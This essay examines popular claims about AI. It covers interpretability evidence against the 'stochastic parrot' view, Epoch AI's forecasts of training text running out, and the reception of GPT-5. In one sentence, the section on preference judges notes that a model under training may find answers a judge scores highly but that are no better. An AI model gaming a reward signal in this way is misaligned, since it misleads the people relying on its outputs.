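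In an appendix to their 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU", Bender and Koller argued that no language model trained only on text could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", because the answer requires knowing what the words mean. Models now complete such sentences easily, so either they know what the words mean or the task never required it.

According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender has also said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using a model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is wrong, because models have found valid proofs, which a toy that answers at random wouldn't do. She may mean that models are trained to produce probable text and that truth is a by-product. That is a fair description of pretraining, but it fits reinforcement learning less well,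 since reinforcement learning often rewards right answers.

But the training task doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a good procedure either. A rough shortcut may lower the penalty almost as much and be easier to learn. Researchers have to examine the network's internal computations to find out which one it uses.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues used the game to study a small language model, Othello-GPT, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023).

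Researchers trained a model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C4, and the model's only task was to predict the next square. The researchers told it nothing about a board, colours or rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

To rule out memorisation, researchers trained another copy of the model without any game that began with one particular opening move, then tested it on those games. It predicted illegal moves 0.02% of the time.

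The researchers next trained a probe, a small separate program that reads the numbers inside Othello-GPT partway through a game and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. It was wrong on 1.7% of squares. When they did the same with an untrained network, the error was 26.2%, so the information about the board came from training.

A network may contain information that it never uses, so the researchers tested whether the model used its internal board by changing it. They picked a disc, adjusted the internal numbers until the probe read it as the other colour, and let the model finish its prediction. The model's predictions closely followed the altered board, even though the list of moves it had received was unchanged. If it had been relying only on patterns in that list, its predictions should have had no particular connection to the altered board. Measured against the legal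 moves on that board, the model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the internal numbers alone. The method worked even on boards that no legal game could produce.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a much simpler probe, one that only computes weighted sums, works well if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This largely answers the objection that the original probe, itself a small neural network, had worked out the board instead of reading it from the model.

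Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves, but it came to represent the state of the board, which the lists never mention. This refutes the general claim that next-token training can produce nothing beyond surface statistics. However, a network can perform well without an accurate model of its subject. Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained many streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

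### Working concepts in large models

There are signs that something similar happens in chatbots trained on the web, not just in models trained on Othello, which has exact rules and only 64 squares. One is the experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, in which swapping Texas for California changed "Austin" to "Sacramento". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar swaps on a larger scale, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

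Their tool, the Jacobian lens, links patterns of activity inside the model to words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers computed these tables for the step from each layer of the network to the last one, and averaged them over a thousand sample texts. They used the averages to identify which internal pattern makes the model more likely to produce each token in its vocabulary, now or later. They could then list the words a model was disposed to say at any point, including words it never went on to say.

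Given the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the researchers used the lens to find it in the model's middle layers. When they replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer became 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that each require an unstated intermediate fact. Swapping that fact produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate fact also took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first and works out the number from it. If the pattern for "ant" simply contained a bit of the pattern for "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

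In another test, they replaced France with China inside the model as it answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. A system that had only learned which words tend to appear near "France" would have no single internal item that all three answers depend on. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words.

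These results call for some caution because the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, the researchers call it an imperfect tool, and they were studying their employer's own models. Outsiders can try the method, though, and *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Some swaps failed, but the claim that models use only surface statistics still doesn't explain the ones that succeeded.

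### Whether models reason

The models that Gurnee and colleagues studied sometimes reason without writing anything down, if reasoning means working out intermediate conclusions and using them to reach an answer. Asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49. The lens used to inspect its internal activity showed 21 becoming prominent first, then 42, and 49 only near the end, in the order the calculation requires.

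Another of their experiments suggests that the parrot metaphor is partly right. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of Spanish with that of French. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

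The model can evidently continue a text without the concepts it uses to answer questions about that text. When the researchers suppressed those concepts more broadly, the model could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Sceptics are therefore right that these models, too, can write fluently without reasoning, but they are mistaken if they assume the models do nothing else.

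This may also help explain why a model can prove a theorem but fail an arithmetic problem that mentions that a few kiwis are small. It could solve one problem by working through it and get a similar one wrong by answering from a familiar pattern instead. Nobody has shown that this happened with the kiwi problems, which researchers gave to older models, but people make similar errors when they answer too quickly.

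Some researchers set a higher bar. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that reliable reasoning requires explicit manipulation of symbols, as in algebra or a computer program. By that standard, a network that usually gets the right answer some other way may not be reasoning. This is a serious position about what reasoning is and how far to trust systems without it. It differs from the popular claim that AI cannot reason, which people generally take to mean that it can't work out anything new, and which the Erdős proofs contradict.

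### Meaning, accountability and experience

Of these claims, the one about real understanding is the hardest to test. In *Parrots vs. Sparks*, a Computer History Museum debate, Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued over whether chatbots really understand. More test results could not have settled the question, just as tracing how Claude adds 36 and 59 does not settle whether it understands addition.

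Someone who thinks understanding means having the right internal concepts and using them correctly can cite the spider and the ant as evidence that AI understands. Bender thinks meaning involves a speaker who intends to communicate something, so on her view the internal "spider" is only more form connected to other form, however well it works. Nothing measured so far refutes this. Bender and Inie (2026) write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. But if no performance could count as evidence of intelligence, we can't infer from a system's lack of intelligence what it will be unable to do, and someone who holds that AI will never be intelligent may still have to expect it to prove theorems.

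Bender and Inie are also concerned with responsibility. When people say that a chatbot "made a mistake", they treat the software as the one who acted and leave out the company that built it. Some philosophers go further and hold that asserting something means making oneself answerable for it. A person who gives false medical advice can be blamed, sued or asked to explain herself. A chatbot can produce an explanation on request, but even one whose medical advice was always correct would have no money or reputation to lose.

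Whether AI is intelligent is a separate question from whether it has subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings to global workspace theory, which says that information in the brain becomes conscious when many separate processes can use it at once. They claim only that language models share some of the functions the theory describes, and take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. They also note differences, such as the brain's repeated back-and-forth signalling, which doesn't happen in a single pass through the network.

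Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory. Their commentary is titled *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). *J-Space* concludes that the experiments do not show whether Claude has experiences. Even a perfect match with the theory would not persuade everyone that it does, because some philosophers and neuroscientists think the theory explains how the brain uses information but not why any of it feels like something.

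## The belief that progress stopped because training data ran out

The claim that AI ran out of training data began as a careful forecast about one input, the text that people have written and put online. Scientists, executives and journalists kept shortening the claim as they repeated it, until a reader could easily conclude that AI had stopped improving.

### How a forecast about text became a report about progress

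Epoch AI published an early forecast of a training data shortage in November 2022. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. It added that the shortage might slow progress in machine learning.

By June 2024 the researchers had revised the date, because others had found that carefully filtered web pages can make better training text than hand-picked collections, and that a model can go through the same text several times with little loss. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the public human-written text usable for training came to about 300 trillion tokens. They were 80% confident that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. They also wrote that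 using all the text would not necessarily stop progress.

Fortune (2024) used the word "bottleneck" in its coverage of the forecast. It included the forecast's dates, but told readers that systems like ChatGPT could soon run out of "what keeps making them smarter". That phrase makes text sound like the only source of improvement.

The slogan for this belief came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist. In December 2024 he told NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that "we've achieved peak data and there'll be no more". He also showed a slide saying that pretraining "as we know it will end" (Low, 2024). But Sutskever was predicting a change of method. He said that existing data could take AI further, and according to McKay's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, he expected future systems to reason and to act more independently.

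Sutskever's comparison of data to fossil fuel is misleading in one respect. Burning oil destroys it, whereas developers can train every new model on the same text. The Decoder noted this at the time and suggested that he meant the knowledge in the text, which doesn't increase when someone copies the file. When the text runs out, developers keep the gains they have already made, but they can no longer improve a model by giving it more text than the last one had.

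A few weeks earlier, Sutskever had told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The essay *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* quotes the Reuters report but introduces it as his acknowledgement that "scaling has plateaued". Leaving out "pretraining" changes the claim, because developers scale up other things too.

Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, went further in January 2025. "The cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training," he said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025), adding that this happened "basically last year". According to Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says all human data for AI training exhausted in 2024* (2025), he also said that AI hardware was advancing and that AI software was moving to synthetic data, training material produced by AI models instead of people. PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training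 Data?* (2025) combined his remarks with Sutskever's and explained that, if they were right, developers had already used all the available data on the internet.

A year later, the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제 wrote in *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* (roughly, "AI with nothing left to learn: will people become unnecessary?") that AI's learning was entering a period of stagnation, though it called this more a change in how AI grows than a disaster. *AI summer, data winter*, a 2026 commentary from Data Stewards, suggests that seemingly exponential growth may be approaching a "structural ceiling". In November, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Stanford AI100 report* that, according to a Stanford study, scaling is hitting limits.

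Few of these writers claimed that AI had stopped improving. But someone who half remembers the headlines can easily recall "public text" as "data", "may be fully used by 2032" as "has run out", and "might slow" as "has stopped".

The belief is wrong whether or not Musk was right about the text. Even if developers had used all of it by the end of 2024, progress continued afterwards, with the olympiad results of July 2025 and the Erdős proofs of 2026. If some text was still unused, running out can't have stopped progress. A more careful sceptic might reply that the shortage is real and its effects are still to come, and that objection deserves a proper answer.

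### How much text there is

The forecast comes from a technical paper, *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues revised in 2024. They estimate that Google's index contains 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. When they allow for the uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

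Much of this text is junk. Villalobos and colleagues judge that, after removing duplicates, developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models noticeably worse. They count the remaining text more than once, because models can learn from repeated passes. As a rough check, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and counting each of those three times gives the headline figure of 300 trillion. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

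According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power that developers use for pretraining quadruples each year.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the stock the newest models have used. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Meta did publish a figure for Llama 3, released in 2024, which used 15 trillion tokens, or 5% of the estimated stock. Musk may have known how much text his own company had used, but the public evidence neither confirms nor refutes his claim.

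### How long the text would last

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and takes its name from their model Chinchilla. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write it as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average prediction error, N is its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Researchers estimate the other values from experiments. E is the error that would remain for a model of unlimited size with unlimited text, since nobody can predict every word. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows.

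Both terms shrink more and more slowly, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total computing power, C, is therefore

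C ≈ 6 × N × D

With 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, and so

C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Training a model with 15 trillion parameters on the full stock of 300 trillion tokens of text would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. A larger training run would need more text than that, or would have to depart from the best balance between model size and data.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The limit is 54 times as high. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would reach the limit about 2.5 years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, around the beginning of 2028.

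Villalobos and colleagues also estimate 2028, but with a higher limit of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, because they expect the stock of training data to be closer to 400 trillion tokens when developers exhaust it.

Large errors in the estimate of the stock make little difference to the date. With only 100 trillion tokens, the limit would come about 1.1 years after Grok 4, and with 1,000 trillion, about four years after. Changing the assumed growth in computing power has a smaller effect. The central estimate, which assumes fivefold growth a year, would be 2.9 years with fourfold growth and 2.2 years with sixfold growth.

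The figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes reuse of text, so reuse doesn't add extra time before the limit. Training on a text four times, with no loss from repetition, would be like having four times as much text. That would allow 16 times the computing power, or about 1.7 years of growth. If reuse accounts for a factor of four in the figure, then without it the limit would come about 1.7 years sooner.

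The calculation also assumes that developers can access all of this text, but many website owners now block them. Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells* cites a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, which found that between 2023 and 2024 owners closed off 25% of high-quality sources to AI companies. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites use some form of blocking. Losing a quarter of the entire stock would bring the limit forward by only about four months, although losing the best quarter would do more harm.

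### Why small models use up text faster

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given training budget. But companies also pay for computing power each time someone uses the model, so they often train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, on much more text per parameter. Researchers call this overtraining. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 200 tokens per parameter.

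Overtraining can change the date considerably. The table applies the same formula to a stock of 300 trillion tokens.

| Tokens per parameter | Operations when the text runs out | Compared with Grok 4 | Years of growth after Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (best for training) | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 54 times | 2.5 |
| 100 (overtrained 5 times) | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 11 times | 1.5 |
| 200 (overtrained 10 times) | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 5.4 times | 1.0 |
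| 2,000 (overtrained 100 times) | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 times | already past |

Villalobos and colleagues similarly estimate that the text would run out in 2027 with fivefold overtraining and in 2025 with hundredfold overtraining, which they think could sometimes be the most profitable choice. Musk's claim is therefore less absurd than it sounds, because a developer that overtrained its largest models very heavily might already have run short. It could still improve its models by adding parameters, but they would be more expensive to run.

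A developer that had used all the text at the recommended ratio could still enlarge its models. In the Chinchilla formula, the third term would stay constant, but the second would keep falling towards zero. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that enlarging models this way could yield as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in computing power normally does. After that, progress from pretraining would flatten out.

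That estimate is probably too hopeful. The formula assumes that a shortage of text reduces accuracy equally in large and small models. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on between 100 million and 400 million different tokens, going through the text repeatedly, and found that the shortage lowered accuracy more in larger models. If the same is true at full scale, developers without new text will gain less from bigger models than the formula predicts. However, their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, and the effect may differ in models thousands of times as large.

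### Going through the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage of training text is to repeat it. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in 2023. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises their finding that up to four passes through a text are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains fall off quickly. A model that sees a passage too often starts to memorise its wording, which lowers the error on that passage but doesn't help with others.

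Researchers have since found ways to get more out of repeating training data. One is to penalise large weights much more strongly during training, which makes memorising harder. Xu and colleagues tried this on a model with 257 million parameters and a training set of 100 million tokens. The model's average loss on unfamiliar text, a measure of prediction error, fell from 3.88 to 3.42, so the probability it typically gave to the correct next token rose from about 2.1% to 3.3%. They then also trained models on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, to prevent them from simply reproducing memorised text. This improved the models about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text would have.

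*Pre-training under infinite compute* combined stronger penalties, larger models and ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged. It estimated that the combination needed 5.17 times less data than the usual approach to reach the same result. In the formula above, a fivefold increase in text is worth about two years of growth in computing power.

That would delay the shortage substantially, but the experiment used only 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the stock, and allowed unlimited computing power, which even large developers don't have. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a scaling law that covers shortages of both data and computing power, and distinguishes training runs limited by computing power, by data and by the size of the model. It also finds that extra computing power eventually brings diminishing returns, so careful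 repetition can postpone a shortage of text but can't remove it.

Better filtering also helps. In one study that Villalobos and colleagues cite, researchers got the best results by keeping only the top tenth of a large web collection. Adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. A developer can therefore get a better model by discarding most of its text, which is evidence against the idea that progress depends simply on the number of words.

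### Pictures, private messages and paid writers

Developers can also train on material other than public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion. If all of this were usable and taught a language model as much as text does, it would postpone the limit by a little over two years at the current rate of growth. Both conditions are generous, and Villalobos and colleagues conclude that images and video alone would not prevent a bottleneck. (Whether a system needs sensory experience for other reasons is a question about bodies, not about the amount of data.)

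Private text is also plentiful. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and using all of it would postpone the limit by about a year and a half. But Villalobos and colleagues doubt this will happen, because training on people's messages would gravely violate their privacy, much of the writing is poor, and competing companies own different parts of it. Organisations hold still more data in databases they don't share, as *Rethinking AI data* points out. Musk was therefore wrong if he meant that AI had taken in everything people know.

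AI companies already pay for some training material. Exame reports that the publisher News Corp has announced licensing deals worth about $400 million, and that the discussion site Reddit receives about $60 million a year for its content.

Paying people to write new text would be a hopeless way to enlarge the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues imagine ten million people who each type 40 words a minute for eight hours every day. For hundreds of billions of dollars in wages, they would produce 70 trillion words in a year. That is less than a third of the estimated stock, and a developer would use it up within months. Paying specialists makes more sense for teaching a model a particular skill, and 아시아경제 reports that large technology companies now spend heavily on having experts write difficult problems for their models.

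### When models learn from other models

AI models can write far more than people can. By 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day. But training on this output can make a model worse.

Shumailov and colleagues described the danger, which they call model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. Within a few generations, the models were producing nonsense. In one example, a text about medieval church architecture ended in a list of differently coloured jackrabbits.

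When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain bird, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. It writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor never learns that the bird exists, so it can't include the bird in the next model's training data. Over many generations, more rare facts disappear in this way, and each model also adds its own errors.

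아시아경제 compares the process to photocopying a photocopy and calls it a fatal structural flaw. The comparison fits an experiment in which each model is trained only on the previous model's output. Developers can instead add the synthetic sentences to the original text, which they still have. The real sentence about the bird then stays in the training set even if the model stops producing it.

In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models deteriorated with each generation when synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but did not collapse when the researchers kept the original data and added each new batch of synthetic text to it. Villalobos and colleagues cite this study among several that found benefits in mixing human and synthetic text, although they say only that mixing helps "to some extent".

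Developers also want added text to improve the model, not just avoid collapse, and text that restates what the model already knows may add nothing. According to Stanford HAI, synthetic data was still not replacing real data in pretraining in 2026. Musk's suggestion that AI could switch from human writing to its own is therefore unproven, at least for that stage of training. Synthetic data works best when something other than the model can separate good output from bad.

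### Practice with answers that a program can check

In mathematics, programming and games, a program can often check a model's answers, so reinforcement learning can train the model on material it produces itself. The check keeps out most of the errors.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek provided a well-documented example in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. To create an experimental version called R1-Zero, the company took a base model it had pretrained on nearly 15 trillion tokens and gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and a program scored them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer or running the code on test cases.

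DeepSeek then compared each attempt with the others at the same problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, of which four are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The training program makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. After many rounds of this, R1-Zero's success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, although nobody had shown it long solutions to copy.

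People had still written the problems and answers, but the model can generate many pages of reasoning about a problem and answer that take up only a few lines. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, describes this as using computing power to generate data. It concludes that human text may run out by 2030 but that data as a whole will not, because developers could keep increasing computing power while adding human material much more slowly.

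In September 2025 the same researchers gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which scaling had not yet brought much improvement. Within about a year, AI had proved some of the conjectures on the Erdős list. Outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from reinforcement learning, because developers publish few details about how they trained these systems. But proofs are well suited to reinforcement learning because Lean can score them automatically.

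Reinforcement learning still depends on human text, however. A model learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts, so if all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, it learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but if it succeeds once in ten thousand tries, the chance is under 0.2%. DeepSeek could start from a 16% success rate because pretraining had already taught the model a good deal of mathematics. A model with poor pretraining would have had far fewer successes to learn from.

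### Where a shortage could still matter

A more defensible version of the belief is that AI will keep improving where a program can check the answers but may run short of good data elsewhere. No program can check whether a historian has weighed her sources fairly, whether a company should enter a new market, or whether a translation of a poem is any good. Even when the right answer eventually becomes clear, it can take years, as with a patient's long-term recovery. Villalobos and colleagues say it is unclear whether the success of synthetic data in mathematics and games will extend to fields where checking is harder.

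Instead of using a checking program, developers can ask people which of two answers is better and train a second model to predict those preferences, as DeepSeek did for some of the general tasks in the finished R1. They can also have a model criticise its own drafts. But such a judge is only as good as the human judgements behind it, and a model under training may find answers that the judge scores highly but that are no better. Collecting more expert judgements is expensive. 아시아경제 quotes Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, who says that AI now needs data carefully labelled with complex reasoning and human values, and that the cost of producing and checking it is rising steeply.

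Training text may also run short in some languages before others. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If its share of usable text is the same, there are about 4 trillion tokens in Chinese, roughly a quarter of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Chinese developers can train on English too, and a model can apply much of what it learns in one language to another. Chinese law and local customs are harder to learn from English text, which may be why the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

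Recent progress fits this narrower worry. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* says that Bengio and colleagues found the greatest improvements in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous operation, and that gains increasingly come from work on models after their initial training. Work in mathematics and programming is the easiest to check automatically, but that also makes progress there the easiest to measure, so researchers could be missing improvements elsewhere.

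Experts have long taken seriously the risk that a lack of data will stall AI progress, without treating it as the likely outcome. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI. Villalobos and colleagues think that developers will need new methods to sustain progress beyond 2030 but expect them to succeed, partly because companies will spend more on the problem as text becomes scarcer. Their forecast depends on methods nobody has yet invented, so a sceptic can reasonably be less confident.

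Much depends on whether practice on checkable problems also improves a model's work on other problems. Some benefit seems likely, because habits such as trying another approach or looking for a contradiction are useful in law as well as in algebra. But a lawyer also needs to know what a judge will find persuasive, which algebra doesn't teach. The case for a data shortage in law and history would be much stronger if models kept improving at mathematics for several years while experts who didn't know which model had written each answer saw no improvement in the legal or historical work.

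## The belief that AI has reached a ceiling

People who say that AI has "hit a wall" may mean that progress has stopped, that it is slowing, or that today's methods will never match human ability. Each claim needs different evidence, because progress could slow sharply without stopping, and models could improve every year for a decade and still level off below what a competent person can do. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted "there is no wall" in November 2024, he didn't say which claim he was denying.

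### The reports of late 2024

Altman was replying to Gary Marcus, who had written that his own predictions of diminishing returns were coming true. Several news organisations had just reported that bigger models were disappointing their developers. According to TIME, an unreleased OpenAI model called Orion had failed to meet expectations in internal tests, and other leading companies were also gaining less than before from extra data and computing power. OpenAI released Orion three months later as GPT-4.5.

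Investors and executives were saying similar things. An essay in Fortune (2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen saying that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". It also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who welcomed the debate and pointed out that scaling laws are "not physical laws". They are patterns that have held so far, like Moore's law, the long-lasting trend towards more transistors on each chip.

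An Anthropic spokesperson told TIME that the company had seen no deviation from scaling laws. That could be true even if the new models were disappointing. A scaling law predicts how often a model will guess the next token correctly, but no law predicts how much more useful a model will be if it guesses slightly better. After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, thought an ordinary improvement felt like an anticlimax to them because they had expected the next models to write a PhD thesis.

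Almost everyone quoted had something to gain. AI companies needed investors to believe in continued progress. Ilya Sutskever, who said the gains from bigger models had levelled off, had just founded a company with less computing power than its rivals.

Marcus made two different claims that month. He told TIME that "now it seems like we are stuck", which later measurements contradict. In The Star's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, he called it "just a fantasy" that language models would become AGI if developers kept scaling them. The second claim could be true even if models went on improving for years.

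Developers already appeared to have another way forward. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1-preview, which improved its answers by generating a long chain of thought first. TIME described its results as mixed, because it beat the older GPT-4o on several benchmarks and fell short on others. Scott Stevenson, whose company makes AI software for lawyers, told The Star that scaling on language data alone was destined to hit a wall, but he said letting models think for longer had brought "radical improvements".

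### What 475 researchers were asked

The belief seemed to gain scientific backing in March 2025, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said the report had found that 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up large language models was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI.

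The survey question was whether "scaling up current AI approaches", which include more than language models, could reach human level. Respondents who answered "unlikely" could still have expected rapid progress. Live Science conflated doubts about reaching human level with a stall in progress by adding that recent releases "appear to stagnate". A reader could easily conclude that three quarters of AI researchers thought progress had stopped.

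The 76% is probably not a share of all 475 respondents either, because respondents chose which themes to answer questions about (AAAI, 2025). About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a body. If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, the 76% would be between 110 and 200 people. Two thirds of all respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Academics are less likely to have seen unreleased models, but they have less financial stake in the answer.

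Live Science also reported that 79% of respondents thought perceptions of AI don't match reality. The figure comes from *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), a chapter led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose questions only 36% of respondents answered. The chapter presents the result as a complaint about hype, which is probably what most respondents meant. But the statement they rejected was only that perception "matches the reality", so someone who thought the public underrates AI would have rejected it too.

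The survey is still good evidence that doubts about present methods were common among researchers in early 2025, and that people who hold these doubts are not ignorant of the field. It is weak evidence of what those researchers would say now. Some respondents cited GPT-5's absence as a sign of trouble, but OpenAI released it about five months later.

### Why GPT-5 looked like a small step

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and many people were disappointed. In *GPT-5*, Peter Wildeford collected the views of testers he trusted and found a consensus that the model was an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt didn't find it noticeably better at mathematics. A University of Edinburgh article speculated that GPT-5's new reasoning model might just be another way of making existing models work harder.

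The computer scientist Cal Newport published the best-known reaction five days after the launch, in the New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* Its subtitle called GPT-5 the latest product to suggest that progress on language models "has stalled". In a passage quoted by onfocus (2025), Newport wrote that critics like Marcus seemed "increasingly moderate", and asked readers to consider a near future in which AI might not get much better. He later told NPR that GPT-5 was "a great piece of technology", but not the transformative one "we had been promised ever since GPT-4", as quoted in Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s All Things Considered*.

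Criticism of the promises made about GPT-5 was fair, but whether progress had stalled depends on which earlier model GPT-5 is compared with. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, it scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4, released 29 months earlier, but only 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Nine other models had held the top score between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people who had kept up with the releases had already seen most of the improvement.

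Almost everyone remembers GPT-4 as a huge leap over GPT-3. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 at almost the same pace, as measured by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI found that the horizon grew by a factor of 36 in the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and by a factor of 25 in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It therefore doubled about every 6.4 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second.

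OpenAI had used roughly 100 times as much computing power to train each numbered generation of GPT as the one before, which led people to expect more of GPT-5. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the company probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers used to use about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training, the stages that follow it. With the reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models, they could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now match the result with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model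 as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and its competitors were catching up.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds a commercial reason. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as "a big disaster" because it thought the model was worse at programming than a smaller one from Anthropic. These accounts are informed guesses, since OpenAI doesn't publish how much computing power it uses. If they are right, the disappointment with GPT-4.5 was evidence that one way of improving models had become poor value, and OpenAI used a different one to make GPT-5.

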